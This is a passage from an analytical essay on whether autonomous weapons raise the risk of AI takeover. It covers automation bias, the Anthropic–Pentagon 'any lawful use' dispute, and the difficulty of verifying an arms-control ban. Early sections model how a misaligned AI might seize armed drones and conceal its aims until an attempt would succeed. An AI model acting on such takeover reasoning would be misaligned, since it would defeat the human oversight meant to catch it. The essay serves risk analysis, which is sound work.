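Suppose such a warning had a 50 per cent chance of coming in time and leading people to solve the problem. The risk would fall from 1.25 to about 0.6 per cent without normalisation and from 2 to 1 per cent with it, so normalisation would add about 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.75. Warnings could therefore help a great deal, but normalisation would still add some risk unless warnings were almost certain to work.

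Normalisation would also remove some of the warnings that failed attacks provide. An AI at 70 that attacked without access to an army would lose, and people could study what had happened, but with the army's drones it would win. In the example, the chance of a failed attempt falls from 3.75 to 3 per cent. The remaining failures might be more convincing, since a failed attack with armed drones would be hard to dismiss as a software bug, but they might also kill thousands of people.

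The more serious difficulty is that an AI good at judging its chances would not make an attempt it expected to fail. Warnings would come mostly from systems that overestimated themselves or were too weak to assess their chances. As AI improved, failed attempts might become rarer even if its aims were no better, and people could mistake the decline for success in making AI safe. They might also train a model to avoid the behaviour they had caught without changing the aim behind it.

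Even a clear warning helps only if people act on it. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after worrying test results, but officers at war would find it harder to stop using a suspect model if their air defences depended on it. An army that could still fight without the model could switch it off much more easily after the first warning.

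## Whether accepting autonomous killing loosens control over other AI systems

Autonomous weapons could add to existential risk even if no AI ever took control of one. People who get used to machines killing without a human decision may also accept weaker control over police robots, the general-purpose models used in command posts, and the systems that AI companies develop. An AI that attempted a takeover would then have been under less supervision beforehand.

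This route matters even if the weapons themselves would never determine whether a takeover attempt succeeds. In the earlier example, there is a 5 per cent chance of an attempt, and a quarter of attempts come from AIs that could win without an army. If looser supervision raised the chance of an attempt to 6 per cent, the risk from those AIs alone would rise from 1.25 to 1.5 per cent.

Control could be lax over both autonomous weapons and other AI systems without one causing the other. Fast missiles lead navies to automate their guns, while competition leads companies to release models early, and either could happen alone. Accepting autonomous weapons loosens control over other AI systems only if getting used to the weapons makes people demand less control over those systems.

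### How practice sets the standard of control

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, has a theory of how this could happen inside armed forces. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) distinguishes legal norms, which range from treaties to voluntary declarations, from social norms, which are mostly unwritten ideas of what is appropriate. Governments broadly agree that people should control the use of force, but they disagree about how much control is enough. Bode argues that armed forces have for decades been settling that question through the weapons they design and use.

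Suppose a navy fears missiles that skim the waves and arrive within seconds. Engineers design a gun that finds and shoots them by itself, with a button that lets the operator cancel. The navy buys the gun, and instructors teach sailors to watch the screen. Nobody has declared that a few seconds and a cancel button amount to adequate control, but this arrangement is the obvious example when another navy wants such a gun or diplomats ask what "human control" means in practice. Bode stresses that nobody intended this arrangement to become a standard.

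Her main evidence comes from air defence systems, which at least 89 militaries use. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 of them. In automatic mode, five of the short-range systems, including the Dutch-made Goalkeeper and Russia's Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. If an operator needs three seconds to take in an alert, that leaves about three seconds to work out whether it is wrong.

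Bode and Watts conclude that operators have gone from controlling these weapons to supervising them, with little to do until they suddenly have to act. They argue that an operator needs to understand how the system picks targets, know what is going on around it, and be able to question its choices, not just press "cancel".

The best-known failure happened on July 3, 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried the Aegis air defence system and was fighting Iranian gunboats. Its captain decided to fire only four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. In that time Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and gave the old number to a US Navy jet landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change. His crew told him the airliner was descending, although the system showed it climbing.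 The frigate Sides had the same radar data but no Aegis, and its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter.

The crew misread correct information, so this is not a clear case of people trusting a machine too much. Some analysts even class it as under-trust. Bode and Watts blame the complexity of the crew's work with the machine. The Navy's response fits Bode's theory better than the accident does. The Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned the displays, but the accident didn't lead anyone to reconsider more broadly whether to keep giving such systems more of the work.

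Bode sees the same drift in loitering munitions. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used it to attack militias without human supervision, and STM then said that an operator fully performs the weapon's missions. Bode finds that most such weapons seem to have a latent ability to attack without human approval.

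This is good evidence that the accepted standard of control has fallen within particular kinds of weapon, but weaker evidence that the lower standard spreads from one kind to another. The same pressure for speed could have lowered the standard for each kind separately. Bode and Watts also chose to study accidents, which tend to show human control at its worst. A better test would compare navies that bought automatic guns early with navies that bought them late, to see whether the early buyers went on to adopt looser rules for other AI. E-International Relations extends the argument to remote warfare, but says only that these gradual practices are "likely" to change norms on the use of force.

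War on the Rocks argues that some systems, such as a ship's defences against very fast attacks, work less well with a person in the loop, and that human control can be an illusion that distracts from better safeguards. This argument is reasonable for a gun that can only shoot down missiles, but existential risk could increase if people accept equally little human control over a general-purpose AI model, as they might.

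### Why an approving officer may not provide much control

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested students on a simulated flying task. All had accurate instruments, and some also had a computer that monitored the instruments and gave advice. The computer was usually right but sometimes failed to report a problem or recommended the wrong action.

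When the computer failed to report a problem, students who relied on it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students without a computer. When it recommended the wrong action, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the instruments showed it was wrong. If officers followed wrong recommendations at the same rate, and 50 of the 1,000 targets on a list were wrong, they would approve about 33 of the 50. Students in a simulator can't reliably tell us the exact rate for trained officers, but the experiment shows that adding a person doesn't necessarily add an independent check.

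Experience with AI can change how much people rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave them advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice slightly. Those with a little knowledge were most prone to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. Armed forces that use AI for years might therefore become less likely to trust it too much, if their staff learn how it fails and don't just get used to its being right.

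Trust in one machine can also affect trust in another. Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, had people monitor several gauges in a flight simulator, each with its own automated aid. Participants treated the aids as a single system and relied on a perfectly reliable aid no more than on an unreliable one.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that people's attitudes to one automated system affect how they treat another. It suggests that officers who have had years of good results from a narrow target-recognition program might trust a general model on the same screen before anyone has shown that it is reliable. A few bad failures by the narrow program could also make them suspicious of the general model. But the experiment involved similar aids in one cockpit, so it provides little evidence about whether a successful drone would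 make a hospital or an AI company less careful with its own AI systems.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "any lawful use"

In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon fought to remove limits on a general-purpose AI model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed some uses that Anthropic forbade ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

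These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them through the software or directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor couldn't intervene and Anthropic had no access to the scores. So even before the dispute, Anthropic would have had little chance of noticing if Claude began to misbehave on a classified network.

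In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

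"Lawful" is a much looser limit than it sounds. The law of war would still apply to each attack, but there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so the main specific limits would be in the Pentagon's own directive, which it can rewrite or waive. According to the radio station WFMD, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department didn't want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". That may be true of current plans, but Anthropic was being asked to exchange a contractual limit for a statement of intent.

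On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never have a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect the government from dangerous suppliers, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On deadline day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designations followed in early March under two separate laws.

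The litigation has had opposite results under those laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic had no secret access to Claude once the Pentagon was using it, and that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

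On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person". The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. It also concluded that the designation arose from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not from its public advocacy.

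Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusals to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a potential military operation would violate its terms. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov because, in the case described in the California ruling, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic also worked with the government to fix that problem. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

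Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, Anthropic has a permanent injunction against the first designation, but the Pentagon can still use the second to keep Claude out of its contracts.

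*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side. It says the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander whose air defences depend on a model needs to know that it will work tomorrow. This is a reason to choose a supplier whose terms suit the Pentagon, or to avoid depending on one model, but it doesn't require the Pentagon to stop other contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

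The ruling could make it more expensive for any supplier to limit how its AI is used. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company that insists on limiting autonomous weapons might then lose the Pentagon's contractors as customers too. But OpenAI quickly made a deal that it said kept the same limits, so the Pentagon's pressure hasn't eliminated such limits everywhere.

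The dispute is evidence of pressure to loosen limits on a general model, including a limit on autonomous killing, but it doesn't show that getting used to autonomous weapons caused that pressure. The Pentagon objected to any supplier veto, and would presumably have objected to one that covered only surveillance. A contract limit that keeps a model away from weapons also can't reveal whether the model has the wrong aims.

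The Pentagon also found it hard to stop using Claude. According to the Clearinghouse, it banned other contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months. Judge Lin took the government's continued interest in working with Anthropic as a sign that it didn't really fear sabotage. If the fear was real, though, the Pentagon kept using a model it considered dangerous because it couldn't replace the model quickly. A military that discovered a misaligned model in its command posts might keep using it for the same reason.

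### Police forces and robot makers

Remote-controlled killing has moved from war to policing at least once. In July 2016, police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases. Protests followed, and a week later the board reversed itself. People controlled the Dallas robot and would have controlled San Francisco's, so neither case shows police accepting a machine that chooses whom to kill. The San Francisco protests also show that years of military drone strikes abroad don't necessarily stop people from objecting to police robots that kill.

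In October 2022, six robot makers (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They said they had no objection to the existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves. Ghost Robotics, which didn't sign, had shown a robot dog carrying a rifle at an American trade fair the year before the pledge.

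By 2026 the industry also included Foundation and Scout AI, newer companies that develop robots for combat and never signed the pledge. The industry could therefore have changed even if the original six signatories had not changed their minds. Whether the pledge works also depends on customers. In 2024, Chinese state television showed soldiers with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like a Unitree model, though Unitree said it didn't sell to the military.

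Military demand and the war in Ukraine explain the new companies at least as well as any public acceptance of autonomous killing. There is also no sign that factories have relaxed the safety rules for ordinary robots because armies are buying armed ones.

### Resistance and testing

In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries, published in 2021, 61 per cent of respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons and 21 per cent supported it. But Horowitz found in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) that Americans became more supportive when they read that the weapons would protect their own troops better than the alternatives. Opposition may therefore fade in a war, when governments are also most likely to relax their rules.

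Buying autonomous weapons could also teach armed forces to be more careful. The Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing of a weapon's hardware and software, and further testing after changes. Testers who have seen a drone mistake a lorry for a launcher may examine a general-purpose AI model more closely. But the Pentagon needs enough testers, and in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the staff of its independent operational testing office cut by about half. The directive may therefore now protect less than its wording suggests.

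Wide use of a weapon can also lead to a ban, as happened with poison gas and landmines, so familiarity alone doesn't determine whether people come to accept a weapon.

### City bombing and nuclear weapons

The bombing of cities shows how restraint can collapse. In 1937, German and Italian aircraft bombed the Spanish town of Guernica, and Japan bombed Chinese cities, to widespread condemnation. When war began in Europe in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved not to bomb civilians. Britain and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same, although Germany bombed Warsaw that month. At first Britain mostly limited its raids on Germany to military targets and dropped leaflets on the cities.

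The limits then broke down in stages. After Germany bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, Britain began attacking industry in western Germany. Britain's Butt Report found in 1941 that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have reached their targets had dropped their bombs within five miles of them. Britain continued the raids but chose targets its bombers could hit. A directive in February 1942 made the morale of German civilians, particularly industrial workers, the bombers' main target. In March 1945, American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed roughly 100,000 people.

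Control over nuclear weapons tightened after their first use. After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, President Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his permission. The Eisenhower administration later wanted to treat nuclear weapons like any others, but neither it nor any later administration has used one in war. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 2007) argues that moral revulsion and public opinion helped turn this restraint into a norm, and that fear of retaliation can't fully explain it. For example, the United States didn't use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none.

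The taboo may be weaker among the public than the long record suggests. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked Americans about an imagined war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers. Close to 60 per cent said they would approve of the strike, even when it would kill two million civilians.

Violations were easier to recognise in the nuclear case than in the bombing of cities. Anyone can tell whether a government has used a nuclear weapon, but raids could widen from a factory to the district around it, and then to the whole city, without crossing an equally obvious line. Timing also mattered. Bombing escalated during a long war in which each side could point to the other's raids, whereas Japan surrendered within days of the second atomic bomb and governments could reconsider in peacetime.

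Autonomous weapons look more like city bombers in both respects. A drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen can be changed to pick its own target in the last minute of flight, and then to search a whole forest for one. The wreckage may not show which version it was, and armed forces are making these changes during wars. The Butt Report is also an uncomfortable parallel, because when jamming cuts the link to a drone's pilot, an army can either stop flying the drone or stop requiring the pilot's approval.

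A disaster that clearly resulted from autonomy might still turn opinion against it, as Hiroshima turned opinion against nuclear weapons. But the nuclear taboo restrained the use of those weapons without removing them, and the world had roughly 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. A similar taboo on autonomous attacks could leave armies with huge numbers of connected drones that they had promised not to use autonomously. The taboo might restrain human commanders, but not a misaligned model in control of the drones.

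### How far acceptance has spread

The spread of weaker human control is best documented within targeting. Armed forces have accepted less human control in air defence, and have since bought loitering munitions and target-ranking software that also weaken it. Experiments on automation bias help explain why a person's formal approval can hide the loss of control.

Looser control could plausibly spread from narrow targeting software to general models used in command, but this has not yet been shown. The same officers may use both, on the same screens and under the same approval rules, and the Pentagon has already fought to remove a supplier's limits on a general model. This kind of spread matters most to Khursheed and Turner's argument.

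There is little evidence that accepting autonomous killing makes police, civilian robot makers or AI companies careless. Dallas and the new makers of military robots show that lethal uses are spreading, but not that people are losing control of AI because armies accepted autonomous weapons. AI companies have sometimes become more cautious while armed forces became less so. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds in September 2026, the same month Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command.

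## Whether states would agree to a ban and keep it

Legal limits could stop human control from weakening further, but only if the states that build autonomous weapons accept and obey them. In November 2026, a conference of 128 states came close to opening negotiations on such limits but settled for something vaguer. Compliance with even a firm agreement would be hard to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

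### What the experts agreed on

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. A group of government experts spent three years working on what an agreement on autonomous weapons could contain, and adopted a report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic, unofficial transcript of a meeting the following week, records what the delegations said about the report.

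The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that the law of war applies to it, and calls for control and human judgment so that attacks comply with that law. The American delegate said the group had long been unable to agree on a description. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any weapon that "can" identify, select and engage a target without intervention. If the final text means the same, a drone with its autonomous mode switched off would arguably still count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

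American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post. They removed the human check on targets identified by AI and the requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable. The group also dropped a traceability requirement, which would help investigators work out who was responsible for a wrongful attack.

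Norway also regretted that the final text does not require a person to authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. In the hypothetical command post where a general-purpose model directs twenty drones, such a rule would apply to the model's most dangerous power, changing what the drones attack.

### Prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest

Many of the states that want a treaty favour prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable and weapons designed or used to target people directly. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that people can't meaningfully control.

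All other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC recommends restricting their targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are always military objects. This would exclude bridges, which become lawful targets only because of how an army uses them.

Under this rule, an army could send a drone into the forest to find and destroy rocket launchers by itself, provided its users could predict what it would attack. The army couldn't send the same drone to hunt soldiers, however accurately the drone recognised them. The drone also couldn't choose to attack a timber lorry carrying shells, although a human pilot might lawfully attack it.

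States would still argue over the boundary. A drone that destroys a tank usually kills the crew, so the rule has to depend on what the drone looks for rather than who dies. An army might then program its drones to look for rifles and claim that they target only equipment. A treaty would need to forbid that explicitly.

The September report contains neither of the ICRC's two prohibitions. It restricts systems that can't operate within the law of war, but armed forces already have no right to break that law with any weapon. France saw this as confirming the two-part approach, while Cuba complained that the text didn't reflect it.

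### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

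Support had barely changed since the committee's first such vote in 2023, when 164 states were in favour, but some states had changed their positions. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists India among the five opponents in 2023 and doesn't list the United States among the opponents or abstainers. By 2026, the United States was voting no and India was not. Such resolutions can't oblige states to negotiate or to give up a weapon.

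The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating binding rules. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half the membership.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning of the UN talks in Geneva by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, so much of the week's discussion took place informally and in private. On Thursday the Russian delegation repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

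The states still came fairly close to a stronger result. A draft seen by the news agency AFP proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mostly write down how existing law applies, with room for further rules. In the final decision, reached on November 21, the states instead asked the experts to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. The states have not promised a treaty, but Anews reports that the experts can also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

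Accounts agree that Russia did most to obstruct the talks, but differ on how many other countries welcomed this. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, answered that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia.

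Meyer's view has some support. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's reporting, names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as states that preferred a non-binding agreement. But France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, and in Geneva it sought support for a combination of binding and non-binding measures. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for a text everyone could accept. The United States seems to have opposed a binding treaty without wanting the talks to collapse.

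### What the objectors say

Russia argues that existing law already fully covers these weapons. Its delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing case for new preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does to the people the law protects. Russia accepts that humans should control the weapons but wants each state to decide how. This could make the requirement meaningless, because a government could decide that launching a drone is enough control. Austria warned at the same meeting that differing national interpretations would undermine the law.

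The United States argues that the legal and technical work isn't finished. Its delegate said the experts needed more time to settle how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, and proposed specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges in which states would explain their practice. Before the conference, the United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected that timetable and pointed out that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

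The American request for technical work is reasonable. The drafters of a rule on modified weapons, for example, have to decide whether every software update counts as a modification. But five years is a long time when developers in Ukraine redesign their drones in months, and the United States wants to study some questions that its own diplomats helped remove from the September text.

India says states face different security conditions and that rules must not hold back legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. It wants further deliberation that keeps pace with the technology. China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a next step acceptable to all, without saying whether that should be a binding treaty. A French researcher quoted by The Straits Times calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

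Singapore made a more practical objection. It said it shares the hope for binding rules, but a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use the weapons stayed out. This is a problem for using a treaty to reduce existential risk, since an AI that needed an army would look for one that had the weapons. Supporters of quick negotiations can reply that waiting for the most reluctant states lets those states set the timetable. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) also warn that the weapons may become entrenched in military practice before any rules exist.

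### Why a breach would be hard to see

Suppose two states that patrol a disputed strait sign a treaty requiring a person to approve each attack. Whether a drone waits for that approval may depend on a single software setting. Changing the setting doesn't alter the airframe, warhead or computer, so satellites, which could count missile silos during the Cold War, can't detect the change.

A battle would provide some clues about whether a human chose each target. If 500 drones struck separate moving ships within a minute and the attacker had only 20 operators, it would be hard to believe that people had approved each strike. A drone that found a new target after jamming had cut its radio link would also be suspicious. But lock-on software can lawfully produce similar results, because the operator may have chosen the target just before the link failed.

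The same uncertainty makes it hard for an honest government to prove that it is complying. A rival may switch its weapons to autonomous mode because it fears cheating, even though neither side wanted to break the treaty first.

### Logs, inspections, interlocks and limits on numbers

Engineers could make each drone record the time of an attack, what its sensors detected and who approved it. Each entry could include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if anyone later altered an entry, it would no longer match the code in the next one. A state could give the codes to a neutral body immediately and release the full entries only after an accusation, which would protect its military secrets during the war. The times would also show whether one officer had approved 40 targets in a minute.

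But such a log can only show that nobody changed it afterwards. If a program pressed "approve", the drone would still record an approval. The state being checked also builds the recorder, and when a drone explodes on its target, the log is lost unless the drone has already sent the data home.

Inspectors could visit bases and test drones chosen at random. If 1 per cent of a fleet of 10,000 had illegal equipment, testing 100 drones would give a little under a two-thirds chance of finding at least one illegal drone. If 5 per cent had it, the chance would be over 99 per cent. Sampling therefore works well for detecting forbidden parts but badly for forbidden settings, because the owner can change a setting before the inspectors arrive and change it back when they leave.

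Reading the software wouldn't be enough to verify a ban. Inspectors would have to know that the version they read was the one the army would load in a war, and they couldn't tell from a large neural network's weights what it would do in every situation. An army also has good reason to keep its code secret.

A physical interlock is harder to switch off than a software setting. A drone's detonator could need a signal from a separate circuit that responds only to a key held by an operator. To bypass the interlock, technicians would have to open every drone. If that took 20 minutes each, 500 technicians could convert 100,000 drones in just under three days of continuous work. The interlock would give a rival a little warning, if the rival noticed the work, but it wouldn't prevent a breach.

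The interlock also could not detect whether a person or a computer held the key. An army could connect the operator's console to a computer that approved every request, without modifying the drones. When jamming blocked the approval signal, the interlock would make the drone useless, so soldiers would want to remove the interlock just when the rule mattered most.

States could instead limit the number of armed drones, whatever software they run. This avoids the problem of the hidden setting, and inspectors could probably enforce it for uncrewed warships or large aircraft, which need ports, runways and big factories. It would be much harder to enforce for small attack drones, because workshops can assemble them from hobbyist parts and Ukraine alone makes millions a year. A limit low enough to matter would also take remotely piloted drones away from armies that now depend on them.

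No arms treaty has used these methods on autonomous weapons, so judgments of their value rest largely on reasoning. They look most useful for large machines that take months to build. For small drones, they might expose widespread cheating once a war had begun, but would give little assurance of compliance before then.

### What made states keep or break earlier bans

The interwar rules on submarines are a discouraging precedent for a ban. Under a 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol, a submarine couldn't sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Germany accepted the protocol in 1936. On September 3, 1939, the first day of Britain's war with Germany, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning, apparently because its captain mistook the liner for an armed ship. Germany then relaxed its orders to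 submarines in stages. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The rule that submarines must warn ships before attacking failed mainly because it took away their chief advantage, concealment. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning could be rammed or shelled, and the ship it warned could radio for help. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines, which gave Germany a further reason to attack unseen. Requiring human approval for every drone strike could create a similar problem, because jamming could prevent a drone from receiving approval.

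After the war, the Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but they didn't base his sentence on those violations, partly because Britain and the United States had fought in similar ways.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, shows how a state can stay in a treaty while cheating on a large scale. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969, when its leaders thought germ weapons added little military value to its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

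The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and Soviet leaders, who were cheating, seem to have suspected that the Americans were too. Drone software would be at least as easy to hide as a laboratory, because the same programmers can work on lawful and unlawful versions. But an army that trained thousands of officers to use an illegal mode would have many potential witnesses.

States have kept the ban on chemical weapons best when their enemies could retaliate or inspectors could check. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of poison gas but let states own it. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe held large stocks of gas but didn't use it against each other on the battlefield, largely because each expected the other side to retaliate with gas. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who couldn't retaliate in the same way.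 Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s and faced few diplomatic consequences.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention banned the possession of chemical weapons as well as their use, and created an inspectorate. By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared. Syria used sarin after joining in 2013, so not every declaration was complete. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than drones would be, because nerve agents leave chemical traces and a destroyed stockpile takes time to replace.

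Fear of retaliation might do less to deter states from using autonomous weapons than it did to deter them from using gas. Gas made soldiers on both sides fight in masks and gave neither side a lasting advantage. If autonomous drones let an army keep fighting despite jamming, a government that expects its enemy to use them has reason to use them first.

In 1995, the same forum that is now discussing autonomous weapons produced a ban on lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. States agreed to it before any army had used such lasers widely, and they have mostly kept to it. But they gave up little, because armies could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and had many other ways to stop a soldier. The ban shows that states can prohibit a weapon in advance, but not that they would give up one they consider essential.

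Antena 3 reports that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. A 2003 protocol deals with unexploded munitions left after wars, but states negotiated their bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW.

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines led its members to destroy tens of millions of stored mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five of Russia's neighbours (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) decided to leave. They gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

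These governments left openly rather than cheat, because they thought they might have to defend a long border against an army that had never accepted the ban. The treaty required six months' notice and didn't let a state at war complete its withdrawal until the fighting ended, so states that feared a war had a reason to leave early. An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would put the same neighbours in the same position, and drones would probably matter more to them than mines.

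### A treaty without the main builders

Russia would have to drop its opposition to new restrictions before the CCW could adopt a binding protocol in 2028. That seems unlikely while autonomy is useful in its war in Ukraine. States that want binding rules could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for cluster munitions in 2008, without needing Russian or American consent. South Africa, which supports negotiations, has warned against this because it would deepen divisions between states.

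A treaty of willing states could still affect those outside it. Members could stop their companies from supplying parts and software for prohibited weapons, and allies could become reluctant to operate alongside an army that used them. The landmine treaty probably had some such effect on the United States, which hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades although it never joined. But the United States had plenty of other weapons to use instead, and it supplied mines to Ukraine in 2024 when the need seemed great enough.

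The United States, Russia and China might find narrower limits easier to accept. The US delegation told the Geneva conference that President Trump and President Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, according to Antena 3. The major powers could agree to keep autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces, or to limit large uncrewed warships, which they can count. They would find it much harder to keep a promise that a person will approve every attack by a small drone, because an army could break it overnight and would be most tempted to do so when it was losing.

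## How much risk an obeyed ban would remove

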